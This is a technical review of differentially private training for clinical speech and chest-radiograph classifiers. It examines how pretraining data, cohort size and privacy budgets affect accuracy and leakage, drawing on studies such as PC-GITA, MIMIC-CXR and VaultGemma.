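Radiology researchers can pretrain on several large public collections of chest radiographs, but large public collections of patients' speech are scarce. A speech clinic will therefore often have to choose between a model pretrained on photographs and one pretrained on recordings of healthy people. Tayebi Arasteh, the first author of the radiograph comparison, and a different group of colleagues tested both options on recordings of 100 Spanish speakers, half of whom had Parkinson's disease.

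Without privacy, the network detected the disease with an AUROC of 83.3. With DP-SGD and weights pretrained on photographs, it reached 73.3 at ε = 7.42. Pretraining on English audiobooks read by healthy people raised this to 80.3 at a stricter budget, ε = 4.39. General speech therefore seems to help even when its language and its speakers' health differ from the target. But the evidence is thin because the test set had only 20 speakers. The experiment also doesn't measure how much better pretraining on speech that matched the target would have done.

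The team first trained networks on a much larger German cohort, which shows what private training can do with about 2,000 speakers.

### Voices as pictures

The researchers converted each recording into a log-Mel spectrogram, a picture of sound with time on one axis, 80 frequency bands on the other and brightness showing loudness. Each training example was a random excerpt of 180 time steps, about three seconds. The network was a ResNet18, an image classifier that expects red, green and blue channels, so the researchers gave it three copies of each spectrogram, which let them start from ImageNet weights. They also replaced batch normalization, which DP-SGD does not allow, with group normalization.

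Speech needs protection because a voice can identify a person. To demonstrate the risk, the team attacked a small network early in its training and reconstructed a spectrogram from its gradients. A speech synthesizer then turned it back into identifiable speech. DP-SGD with ε below 10 made the attack much less effective. Like the radiograph attacks, this one needs access to the gradients.

Clinics can also disguise the voices before training. Tayebi Arasteh, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Speech Anonymization on Pathology and Its Limits*, anonymized recordings of more than 2,700 German speakers. Speaker-recognition software made far more errors on the altered voices, while classifiers could still detect most disorders about as well as before. Unlike differential privacy, however, anonymization gives no mathematical limit on what the trained network reveals about each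 recording.

### The German cohort

The German data come from 2,839 speakers and run to about 200 hours. The network had to distinguish four groups:

- dysarthria, a disorder of the control of the speech muscles
- dysglossia, in which a change to the speech organs, for example after oral cancer, affects speech
- cleft lip and palate
- healthy speakers

The team trained on 1,979 speakers and tested on the other 860. The table shows averages over the four groups.

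| Privacy budget | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.87 | 95.1 | 88.3% |
| ε = 2.77 | 97.9 | 94.1% |
| ε = 4.29 | 98.4 | 94.3% |
| ε = 6.36 | 98.7 | 95.0% |
| ε = 7.51 | 98.7 | 95.3% |
| No privacy | 99.9 | 99.1% |

At ε = 7.51, accuracy fell from 99.10% to 95.26%, a small loss for private training but about five times as many errors. All of these networks appear to have started from ImageNet weights. Without a network trained from scratch for comparison, the results don't show how much those weights contributed.

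The German task may also be easier than it looks, because age separates most of the groups and a network could tell many patients from healthy speakers just by recognizing an older voice. The team's breakdown by age lists no one under 30 with dysarthria or dysglossia, and no healthy speaker or cleft patient aged 30 or over. In an overlapping set of recordings, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues counted only 81 healthy adults, whose average age was 24, while the patients with dysarthria averaged 63. The groups also had different speaking tasks. Patients with dysarthria or dysglossia read a fable aloud, while children with a cleft named pictures.

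Comparing speakers within one age band removes this shortcut. Speakers under 15 were either healthy or had a cleft, and speakers aged 50 to 69 had either dysarthria or dysglossia.

| AUROC | ε = 0.87 | ε = 2.77 | ε = 4.29 | ε = 6.36 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleft, all test speakers | 94.9 | 96.9 | 97.5 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| Cleft, under 15 only | 83.4 | 89.6 | 91.1 | 93.1 | 99.7 |
| Dysarthria, all test speakers | 92.8 | 98.1 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 99.9 |
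| Dysarthria, ages 50 to 69 only | 62.1 | 86.0 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 98.2 |

Private training lowered AUROC much more within an age band than over all speakers. At ε = 7.51, the AUROC for clefts fell by 6.3 points among children but by 2.0 points over all speakers. The ordinary network separated the groups almost perfectly within each band, so the recordings contain the information needed to tell them apart. The private networks seem to have learned the easy differences between groups and only part of the harder ones. The within-band figures are probably a better guide for a clinic whose patients and healthy speakers are of similar age.

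#### Accuracy by sex and age

The accuracy gap between men and women was small except at the strictest privacy budget. At ε = 0.87, accuracy on dysarthria was 89.1% for women and 82.6% for men, a gap of 6.5 points. The gap was 1.9 points at ε = 7.51 and 1.0 without privacy. The researchers conclude that private training does not discriminate much by sex when ε is between 2 and 10.

They found a larger problem with age. At ε = 7.51, accuracy in recognizing clefts was 96.1% for children under 15 and 87.4% for speakers aged 15 to 29, a gap of 8.7 points, compared with 2.1 points without privacy. The training set had only 37 cleft patients in the older group and 290 in the younger one. Unlike the gap between the sexes, the age gap widened as the privacy budget increased, because accuracy improved for the children but hardly changed for the older group.

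AUROC gives the opposite ranking. The network separated cleft patients from healthy speakers better at ages 15 to 29 than under 15, slightly at ε = 6.36 (94.9 versus 93.1) and by more than 10 points at ε = 0.87. The accuracy gap may therefore come partly from the researchers' threshold for reporting a cleft, which a clinic could adjust for each age group. Researchers quoted in ICT&Health's *Privacy rethink needed for AI using speech in healthcare* recommend judging privacy methods by their effect on subgroups instead of average performance, and here the subgroup comparison also depends on the measure used.

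#### The privacy guarantee

The team states that its guarantee covers patients, not single recordings. It used δ = 0.001 throughout. The usual convention is to keep δ well below 1/n, but for 1,979 training speakers 0.001 is about twice 1/n. By the standard formulas for Gaussian noise, the same training run that gave the German network an ε of 7.51 would have an ε of roughly 9 or 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵. For the 80 speakers in the Spanish training set, δ = 0.001 is within the convention.

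### Parkinson's disease in 100 Spanish speakers

The Spanish dataset, PC-GITA, contains recordings of 50 Colombians with Parkinson's disease and 50 healthy people of similar age, with 25 men and 25 women in each group. Because the ages are similar, a model cannot use age to tell the groups apart, which was possible in the German cohort. The team trained on 80 speakers and tested on 20.

The small cohort makes private training much harder. With the same privacy budget and number of steps, training on 80 speakers instead of 1,979 requires about 25 times as much noise. The batches were also smaller, at 40 instead of 128. The network has about 11 million weights, so with a noise multiplier of 1, the norm of the noise in one update would be about 84 times that of the largest possible signal, compared with 26 times for the German batches.

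The team pretrained its networks on 363 hours of LibriSpeech, a public collection of English audiobook recordings, read by 921 people. Ganesh and colleagues had used the same collection to study loss landscapes. The networks learned to recognize the reader's sex, and the team trained them on this task without differential privacy. The researchers call this "task-specific pretraining", although the task has nothing to do with Parkinson's disease. Their "no pretraining" networks started from ImageNet weights, so the comparison is between pretraining on photographs and pretraining on speech. None of the networks started from random weights.

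| Starting weights | ε | AUROC | Loss compared with no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | no privacy | 83.3 | – |
| ImageNet | 2.51 | 41.5 | 41.7 |
| ImageNet | 3.26 | 50.1 | 33.2 |
| ImageNet | 7.42 | 73.3 | 9.9 |
| LibriSpeech | 4.39 | 80.3 | 3.0 |

At ε = 2.51 and 3.26 the ImageNet network did no better than guessing. Its sensitivity at ε = 2.51 was 40%, with a standard deviation of 40% over repeated tests, so it must have classified almost everyone as ill in some tests and almost everyone as healthy in others. At ε = 7.42 its accuracy was 69.5%, compared with 81.8% without differential privacy.

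The LibriSpeech weights gave 6.9 points more than the ImageNet weights, at a stricter privacy budget (ε = 4.39). The gain at equal budgets is probably larger, because the ImageNet network's score rose steeply with ε and would likely have been below 73.3 at ε = 4.39.

### How much weight the Spanish result can bear

The small test set is the main weakness. If 10 of the 20 test speakers had Parkinson's disease, as the balanced design suggests, an AUROC near 80 has a standard error of about 10 points, which is larger than the 6.9-point difference between the two sets of weights. Both networks were tested on the same 20 people, which makes the difference more reliable than the separate scores, but a different 20 speakers could still change it considerably.

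The reported uncertainty is much smaller. For example, the team gives a non-private AUROC of 83.27 ± 1.10, where the range comes from testing the same network 50 times on different excerpts from the same speakers. That range doesn't measure how well the network would do on new patients or how much the result would change if the team retrained it.

Some of the reported means also fall outside their own confidence intervals. For the ImageNet network at ε = 2.51, the mean AUROC is 41.53 but the 95% interval runs from 47.47 to 59.83. At ε = 3.26, the mean is 50.10 and the interval runs from 57.19 to 68.49. The non-private network has a mean sensitivity of 72.90, but its interval starts at 76.25. At least one set of numbers must be wrong. The means may be correct, since each reported accuracy equals the average of the reported sensitivity and specificity.

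The privacy budgets are hard to compare because each network's ε depended on when it converged, instead of being fixed in advance. A network with a smaller ε may therefore have trained for fewer steps, so the table partly reflects the effect of stopping early. If the team had fixed a budget of 2.5 from the start, they could have added more noise and trained for longer, which might have worked better.

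If the researchers trained past the stopping point and then went back to it, the true ε is that of the whole run. They describe only a training group and a test group, so they may have chosen the stopping point by looking at results on the test speakers. That would make all the scores somewhat optimistic, and the effect could be large with only 20 people.

The results also lack a non-private network that started from LibriSpeech weights. The only non-private score in the table, 83.3, appears to come from the network that started from ImageNet weights. LibriSpeech pretraining might well have raised that score too, in which case private training lowered the LibriSpeech network's score by more than 3.0 points. Without this run, we can't tell whether speech pretraining reduced the accuracy loss from DP-SGD or gave better features both with and without privacy, as ImageNet weights did on the EyePACS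 retinal photographs.

### Which mismatch matters

The two sets of starting weights differ from the Spanish data in several ways.

| | ImageNet | LibriSpeech | PC-GITA (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modality | photographs | speech | speech |
| Language | none | English | Spanish |
| People | none | 921 audiobook readers | 100 speakers, average age 61 |
| Disease | none | none | Parkinson's disease in half |
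| Task | naming objects | recognizing sex | detecting the disease |

Pretraining on LibriSpeech removes the mismatch in modality but not those in language, disease and task. The improvement therefore suggests that modality matters a great deal for a small private cohort, and that pretraining can help despite the other mismatches. The German networks did well after pretraining on photographs, but they had about 25 times as many speakers and an easier task.

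The team's replacement of batch normalization weakens even this conclusion. The usual ImageNet weights for a ResNet18 come from a network with batch normalization, so if the team used them, they didn't quite fit the altered network. Pretraining on LibriSpeech would then have let the network adjust without the noise of private training, and any long non-private training run could have produced part of the gain.

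The Spanish experiment is cleaner than the radiograph comparison in one respect. The in-domain radiograph network had already learned the target findings during pretraining, whereas the LibriSpeech network had learned only to tell men from women. PC-GITA has equal numbers of men and women in both groups, so a speaker's sex gives no clue to the diagnosis, and the gain must come from more general features. Pitch is a plausible example, since it helps to distinguish men from women and Parkinson's disease can alter it.

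The accuracy lost to the remaining mismatch between the pretraining and clinical data is unknown because no network was pretrained on matching data. Measuring it would require a network pretrained on other Spanish speakers with Parkinson's disease and fine-tuned at the same ε. The radiograph study could measure the corresponding difference, 15.3 points, because it included a network pretrained on in-domain data. The 3.0-point difference between the LibriSpeech network and the non-private one does not isolate the effect of mismatch, because it also reflects noise and different starting weights.

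Separating the effects of these mismatches would take a series of networks that each change one thing. Pretraining on healthy Spanish speech would show the effect of language. Pretraining on the team's own German recordings of 355 people with dysarthria, a disorder that Parkinson's disease often causes, would show the effect of including patients. *Automated Speech Markers of Alzheimer Dementia* is a useful example for the language step, although it does not use differential privacy. It tests whether speech markers of the disease generalize between English and Chilean Spanish speakers, using a picture description task.

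In-domain data for such experiments are hard to get. The German recordings are internal to the University Hospital Erlangen, and access to PC-GITA requires an agreement. Newer shared collections are still small for pretraining. *From voice biomarkers to telemedicine screening* used the Bridge2AI-Voice dataset to detect lesions of the larynx. The study had 205 participants, 69 of them with lesions, and used only features derived from the recordings, without access to the audio.

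### Other private speech models

#### Dementia

In *Differential Privacy Enabled Dementia Classification*, BN, Rajtmajer and Abdullah (2023) trained the same type of network, a ResNet-18 with log-Mel spectrograms as input, to detect dementia in English speakers describing a picture. They used 575 usable recordings from two collections and do not mention pretrained weights in their description of the method. They tried five clipping limits at each privacy budget, and the table shows the best accuracy.

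| ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 50 | ε = 100 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45.9% | 51.5% | 59.0% | 60.3% | 67.5% | 69.3% | 94.2% |

About 58% of the recordings come from healthy speakers, so a network that always predicted "healthy" would score about as well as the private network did at ε = 10. Even at ε = 100, which gives almost no formal protection, the private network scored 25 points below the non-private one.

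The contrast with the German cohort, which lost 3.8 points at ε = 7.51, is consistent with a benefit from pretraining. However, the dementia cohort was also much smaller and lacked the German cohort's strong age differences. The Spanish results suggest that cohort size matters, since ImageNet weights did not prevent accuracy loss in that network at ε = 3.26 either. The dementia study may also contain errors in its privacy settings. A smaller ε should require more noise, but BN and colleagues list a noise multiplier of 10.78 for ε = 0.5 and 16.25 for ε = 1.

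#### Children's speech

The best evidence for speech pretraining outside the Parkinson's experiment concerns speech recognition, a task the pretrained network can already do. Lin (2026), in *Privacy-Enhancing Federated Child Speech Recognition Using Machine Learning*, fine-tuned Whisper-Small, a pretrained speech recognizer with 244 million weights, on stories told by 377 children, 77 of whom had a developmental language disorder. Recognizers like Whisper are trained mostly on adult speech, so the main mismatch between the pretraining data and these recordings is the speakers' age. The experiment simulated two sites that train on their own recordings and share only their model updates. The table shows the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken.

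| Training | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Whisper before fine-tuning | 45.4% |
| All recordings together, no privacy | 9.1% |
| Two sites, no privacy | 9.1% |
| Two sites, DP-SGD with σ = 0.5 | 16.8% |
| Two sites, DP-SGD with σ = 1.0 | 21.3% |
| Same, plus a lookup in each site's own recordings | 11.9% |

With σ = 1.0, private fine-tuning achieved about two-thirds of the improvement that ordinary fine-tuning did. This is surprising if DP-SGD updated all the weights with batches of 16 recordings, because the norm of the noise in each update would then have been nearly 1,000 times the largest possible norm of the signal. A network starting from random weights would probably not learn to transcribe speech under such noise, but Lin did not test one.

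Lin calculates a privacy guarantee of ε = 4.9 for σ = 1.0 and four rounds of training, but the model with the 21.3% error rate was trained for six rounds, so its true ε is higher. The guarantee also covers only single recordings, and each site had about 14 recordings per child. Extending it to all of a child's recordings would multiply ε by about 14, which leaves no meaningful protection.

The result in the last row of the table depends on data that DP-SGD does not protect. After training, each site stores examples from its own recordings and consults the most similar ones when it transcribes new speech. This lowers the error rate to 11.9%, and the stored examples never leave the site. A site with only the shared network and no recordings of its own would have the 21.3% error rate.

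#### Acted emotions

Private training can also appear to lose little accuracy on easy speech tasks. *FedEmoNet* reports 98.5% accuracy at ε = 1 for recognizing emotions in acted speech, 0.57 percentage points below the same system without privacy. Attempts to tell whether a recording had been in the training data did little better than guessing. Actors tend to exaggerate emotions, which makes them easier to detect, whereas the early signs of Parkinson's disease or dementia can be faint. The accuracy loss on acted speech is therefore a poor guide to the loss on clinical speech.

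## Whether the pretraining data are protected

The privacy budget reported for a fine-tuned network covers only the records used in private fine-tuning. It does not cover anything the network memorized during pretraining, and DP-SGD does not erase those memories. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that they persist. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, with and without differential privacy, and had both versions write articles on 250 topics from the Wikipedia pages in its pretraining data. The factual accuracy of the two versions did not differ significantly, so the noise apparently left the older knowledge intact and would presumably leave personal details from pretraining intact too.

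A hospital could truthfully report ε = 1 and still release a network that exposes people in the pretraining data. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) add in *VaultGemma* that the risk is greater when developers publish the weights, because attackers can then probe the network without restriction.

### Data that anyone can reach online

Tramèr and colleagues also argue that using data can be harmful even when the data are accessible online. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2, a language model pretrained on web pages, on customers' messages at ε = 0.1 and advertises the result as privacy-preserving. A man called Peter W. then types the start of a sentence about his phone number, and the model completes it correctly and adds his address and email. The company can only answer that his number was not in the data it chose to protect. The company is fictional, but Peter W. is real, and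 GPT-2 did learn his number from a report he had sent to the government years earlier.

Other pretraining data come from people who never meant to publish them. GPT-2's training data also included a transcript of a private online chat whose participants probably didn't know that anyone had recorded it. A programmer reportedly uploaded the key to a cryptocurrency wallet by accident, a coding assistant memorized it, and another user withdrew the money.

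Tramèr and colleagues argue that these leaks can't be blamed on publication alone, because a model can bring information into settings where nobody would otherwise have found it. They compare this to doxxing, where someone does harm by collecting scattered details about a person and posting them together, even if every detail was already online. They call this a subjective moral argument and leave legal liability aside. The comparison fits language models best, since an image classifier only outputs scores, but classifiers and similar networks can still leak. *ViP* (Yu, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) cites an attack that used part of a training image to extract sensitive information about it from an image network that generates nothing.

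Pretraining on data from people who agreed to it would avoid much of the problem. Ganesh and colleagues think it is realistic to get a small public set from consenting users, and even a small set helps. In a CIFAR-10 experiment they cite, treating 4% of the training images as public raised accuracy at ε = 2 by 7.1 points, from 64.9%. But consent is meaningful only if people understand the risk. Someone who shares data to "help improve this product" may expect the developer to see it, but not all the other users.

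Carefully chosen or licensed collections are another option. Tramèr and colleagues consider Wikipedia low-risk, but note that most of the benefit of pretraining currently seems to come from huge collections that nobody has checked closely. Even ImageNet contains images of children and nudity. A license doesn't ensure privacy either, because the owner of a photograph is often not the person in it. Synthetic images avoid the problem, but pretraining on them helps much less than pretraining on large sets of real photographs.

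Tramèr and colleagues also worry that people who find their details in a "private" model will stop trusting differential privacy where it does protect everyone, as in a census. A developer can prevent that misunderstanding by stating whose records ε covers, but doing so would not protect the people in the pretraining data.

### Patient records as pretraining data

The problem is more serious for in-domain medical pretraining, because the pretraining records are those of patients. MIMIC-CXR, the source of the in-domain weights in the radiograph studies, is available only to credentialed researchers. According to Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, researchers must complete training in the protection of human subjects and sign an agreement that allows only scientific research and forbids sharing access to the data or trying to identify anyone.

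The arguments for treating web data as public are weaker for MIMIC-CXR. The patients did not consent, because the hospital's review board waived individual consent. Access to the radiographs requires a signed agreement, but someone can download a network trained on them without signing anything. Tramèr and colleagues list CheXpert, a comparable collection, among the sensitive datasets that researchers could use to test private training. Researchers who pretrain on MIMIC-CXR without differential privacy are treating the same kind of data as public.

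On the other hand, these images carry no names, so leaking a radiograph would do less direct harm than leaking Peter W.'s phone number. An attacker would need outside information, such as another copy of the image, to connect it to a person. But a successful membership inference attack would still reveal that the person had been a patient at a particular hospital.

### How two privacy guarantees combine

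Private pretraining uses DP-SGD during pretraining to protect the pretraining records as well. Suppose the pretraining satisfies (ε₁, δ₁)-differential privacy for its records, and the fine-tuning satisfies (ε₂, δ₂)-differential privacy for its own records, whatever the starting weights.

If no patient is in both the pretraining and fine-tuning data, the two privacy budgets do not add together. A pretraining record can affect the final network only through the starting weights, and later computation that does not use the record cannot weaken its guarantee. The record therefore keeps (ε₁, δ₁), however many hospitals fine-tune the network. A fine-tuning record has (ε₂, δ₂).

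If a record appears in both stages, its total privacy loss is at most (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂). With ε₁ = 7.93 and ε₂ = 1, the total ε is at most 8.93.

A tighter total comes from Rényi differential privacy, an alternative measure of privacy loss that the accountants in these studies use. It gives a loss ε_α for each value of a parameter α above 1. These losses add up exactly over steps, so T identical steps cost T·ε_α, and the losses of two training stages add in the same way. The accountant then converts the sum to an ordinary ε with

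ε = ε_α + log((α − 1)/α) − (log δ + log α)/(α − 1),

and chooses the α that gives the smallest result. The last term is large when δ is small. Adding the Rényi losses first means paying for the conversion once instead of twice. A rough calculation that treats both stages as plain Gaussian noise, with δ = 6 × 10⁻⁶, gives these totals for a record used in both.

| Pretraining ε | Fine-tuning ε | Simple sum | Rényi total |
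|---|---|---|---|
| 7.93 | 1 | 8.9 | about 8.0 |
| 7.93 | 9 | 16.9 | about 12.9 |

If the pretraining was not private, a record used in both pretraining and fine-tuning has no privacy guarantee. Ramesh and colleagues avoided this overlap by choosing GPT-J, whose pretraining data are public and end in 2020, and fine-tuning it on Wikipedia articles created later. Hospitals may find overlap harder to rule out, because one patient may have had radiographs taken at two hospitals, one of which contributed to a public collection. An image-level guarantee protects each image separately, but the patient's privacy losses add up as they do for a shared record. Neither hospital can easily find such patients without names in the public collection.

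#### Data that resemble the pretraining set

In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning data leak more when they resemble the pretraining data, even without overlap. They privately fine-tuned a language model with a billion weights on text similar to its pretraining data and on text unlike it, then ran membership inference attacks on the fine-tuning records. At ε = 8, the strongest attack had an average AUROC of 78 on the similar text and 73 on the dissimilar text. New passages from a collection of books leaked about as much as passages from the pretraining set (77 and 76).

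With LoRA, the attack scored 71 on similar text and 64 on dissimilar text, but when only the last layer was trained, dissimilar text leaked more (87 against 70). Some of the scores look too high for an attack that relies on the trained model alone. With δ near zero, the formula that caps an attacker's certainty also caps the average AUROC of such an attack at 52.5 for ε = 0.1, but the measured averages were 61 and 64. The attack probably also picked up something else, such as differences between the two sets of text it compared or information in its reference model.

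If the effect is real, in-domain pretraining could make privacy attacks on patients in the fine-tuning data somewhat easier, though still within the limit set by ε. Marek and colleagues recommend auditing pretraining and fine-tuning together rather than fine-tuning alone.

### A privately pretrained radiograph network

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues measured how much protecting the pretraining patients lowers performance. They pretrained their ConvNeXt network on 153,255 MIMIC-CXR radiographs twice, once without privacy and once under DP-SGD at ε = 7.93 and δ = 6 × 10⁻⁶. They fine-tuned both versions on the five target collections, whose patients come from other hospitals. The table shows the average AUROC for both versions and, for comparison, for two sets of weights pretrained on web images.

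| Starting weights | ε ≤ 1 | ε ≤ 3 | ε ≤ 6 | ε ≤ 9 | No privacy in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain, pretrained without privacy | 82.1 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 83.0 | 87.1 |
| In-domain, pretrained privately | 77.2 | 77.5 | 77.9 | 77.9 | 84.4 |
| DINOv3 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 75.1 | 75.4 | 85.7 |
| ImageNet | 66.8 | 70.1 | 72.0 | 72.6 | 84.6 |

Private pretraining lowered AUROC by about 5 points at every privacy budget used in fine-tuning, and by 2.7 points when fine-tuning was not private. At ε ≤ 1, the loss was between 5.1 and 5.9 points on four collections and 2.5 points on UKA-CXR, the German intensive care collection.

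The privately pretrained weights still beat ImageNet weights in all 20 combinations of collection and privacy budget, and DINOv3 weights in 18. The two exceptions were UKA-CXR at ε ≤ 6 and ε ≤ 9, where DINOv3 led by 0.2 and 0.3 points. When fine-tuning was not private, the privately pretrained network trailed DINOv3 on every collection, by 1.3 points on average. A hospital that doesn't need to fine-tune privately therefore gains nothing by using these weights instead of DINOv3's.

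At hospitals left out of training, the privately pretrained network scored 70.6 on average at ε ≤ 1, compared with 76.5 for the unprotected in-domain network and 67.3 for DINOv3. The privately pretrained network also scored higher than DINOv3 for the worst-off patient group (69.7 against 66.3), but its 7.2-point gap between age bands was the widest of all five starting points.

The lead over ImageNet weights may depend on full fine-tuning. In one setting, ImageNet weights tuned with a lighter method such as LoRA came within 1.2 points of the fully fine-tuned, unprotected in-domain network. The privately pretrained network was at least 5 points behind that same network, so ImageNet weights did better by about 4 points. The researchers did not try LoRA with the privately pretrained weights, which would probably gain from it too, though perhaps less than ImageNet weights did.

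The privately pretrained network, like the unprotected in-domain one, had already learned the five findings, which explains part of its lead. Loosening the fine-tuning budget from ε ≤ 1 to ε ≤ 9 added only 0.7 points on average, and the CheXpert score fell from 72.9 to 72.5.

The guarantee for the MIMIC-CXR patients is not strong, because it covers single radiographs and ε is close to 8. Pretraining at a stricter budget would presumably lower performance by more than 5 points, but the study tested only one budget. The main attraction for a hospital is that someone else can do the private pretraining once. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that developers of open medical models release privately pretrained weights with a stated guarantee.

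### Private pretraining on web images

Private pretraining needs far more data than private fine-tuning because the network has more to learn under noise. Yu and colleagues therefore used 233 million images from the LAION web collection. They trained a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in the hidden 75% of each image. Its loss is a sum with one term per image, as DP-SGD requires. Methods such as CLIP compare the examples in a batch with one another, so clipping cannot easily limit the influence of each example.

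They first trained the network on about a million synthetic images, and then on 233 million web images at ε = 8. To test the features, they froze the network and trained a linear classifier on ImageNet without privacy. It reached 55.7% accuracy, compared with 49.8% after the synthetic images alone, so the private pretraining added about 6 points. This gain depended on using large batches. Batches of 98,304 gave the 55.7%, while batches of 8,192 with the same amount of computation gave 43.9%, which is lower than with the synthetic images alone.

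Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned the network privately on ImageNet, with separate guarantees of ε = 8 for the LAION images and the ImageNet images. It reached 50.3% accuracy, more than 10 points above the best earlier network trained from scratch, but starting from the synthetic pretraining alone gave 48.9%. Private pretraining is still far behind the best unprotected weights, with which De and colleagues reached above 86% at the same ε, although they used a larger network and many more images.

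Sander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning*, also used the captions, training a network called DP-Cap to predict each caption from its image. A caption is a short summary of what matters in the picture, so the network uses less of its privacy budget on details such as the background. The table compares the two methods, both trained on the same 233 million images and evaluated with the same ImageNet test.

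| Pretraining task | Private, ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in hidden parts | 56.5% | 62.5% |
| Predicting captions | 63.4% | 77.5% |

Captions raised the private network's accuracy by about 7 points, but protecting the data lowered accuracy by about 14 points. A larger DP-Cap network reached 65.8% accuracy. Each training step used about 1.3 million image–caption pairs, and training the larger network took about 13 days on 128 GPUs.

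The loss was greater when the classifier was trained on few labeled images, which is closer to a small hospital's situation. The next table shows ImageNet accuracy with ten labeled images per class.

| Pretraining pairs | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 233 million | no privacy | 57.9% |
| 233 million | 8 | 31.8% |
| 233 million | 2 | 23.9% |
| 233 million | 1 | 19.9% |
| 23 million | 8 | 13.3% |
| 2.3 million | 8 | 8.1% |

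Even the smallest of these sets is about 15 times the size of the MIMIC-CXR pretraining set. The radiograph network did well with so little data probably because it was pretrained with labels for the same findings it later had to detect. A general-purpose medical network, pretrained privately for tasks not yet chosen, would likely need much more data.

### Language models trained privately from the start

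VaultGemma is a language model with a billion weights that Google trained entirely under DP-SGD and released in 2025. Its training set contained 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, code and scientific articles. Training took 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each, roughly four passes through the data. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and colleagues compare it with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of similar size, and with GPT-2, from 2019.

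| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing the likeliest continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma scored 20 to 29 points below Gemma 3 1B on these tests. Judged by the same tests, its overall usefulness was about that of non-private models from five years earlier. Gemma 3 1B also had newer training data and methods, so private training accounts for only part of the gap.

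Sinha and colleagues also tested for memorization. They took about a million passages from the training data, prompted the model with 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it produced the next 50. Every non-private Gemma model reproduced some passages, but VaultGemma reproduced none, even approximately. The test would miss a private fact expressed in other words.

The guarantee also weakens for repeated text. Some documents appeared up to seven times in the training mixture, and the accounting treats each copy as a separate record. For a sequence with seven copies, the usual conversion gives ε = 14 and δ ≈ 0.0009. Such a scheme protects a phone number on one web page well, but not one that appears on hundreds of pages. Tramèr and colleagues likewise consider guarantees for single sentences insufficient unless developers first remove duplicates.

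The loss of accuracy is large for factual knowledge. Ramesh and colleagues had several models write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of claims that the real articles supported. VaultGemma and GPT-2 both did worse than the non-private Gemma models. Private fine-tuning had a smaller effect. Before GPT-J was fine-tuned on new science articles, 52.1% of its claims were correct. This rose to 56.1% after fine-tuning without privacy and 53.5% after fine-tuning at ε = 8. On articles about AI products that didn't exist when GPT-J was pretrained, private fine-tuning at ε = 8 didn't improve accuracy, which was 32.9% before and 31.6% after.

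Privately trained models often generated false statements in place of facts they had failed to learn. A fact had to appear several times in the training data before a private model learned it, and at stricter privacy budgets even the highest frequencies tested were not enough. A clinical language model trained this way could be least reliable on rare diseases, which appear in few patients' records.
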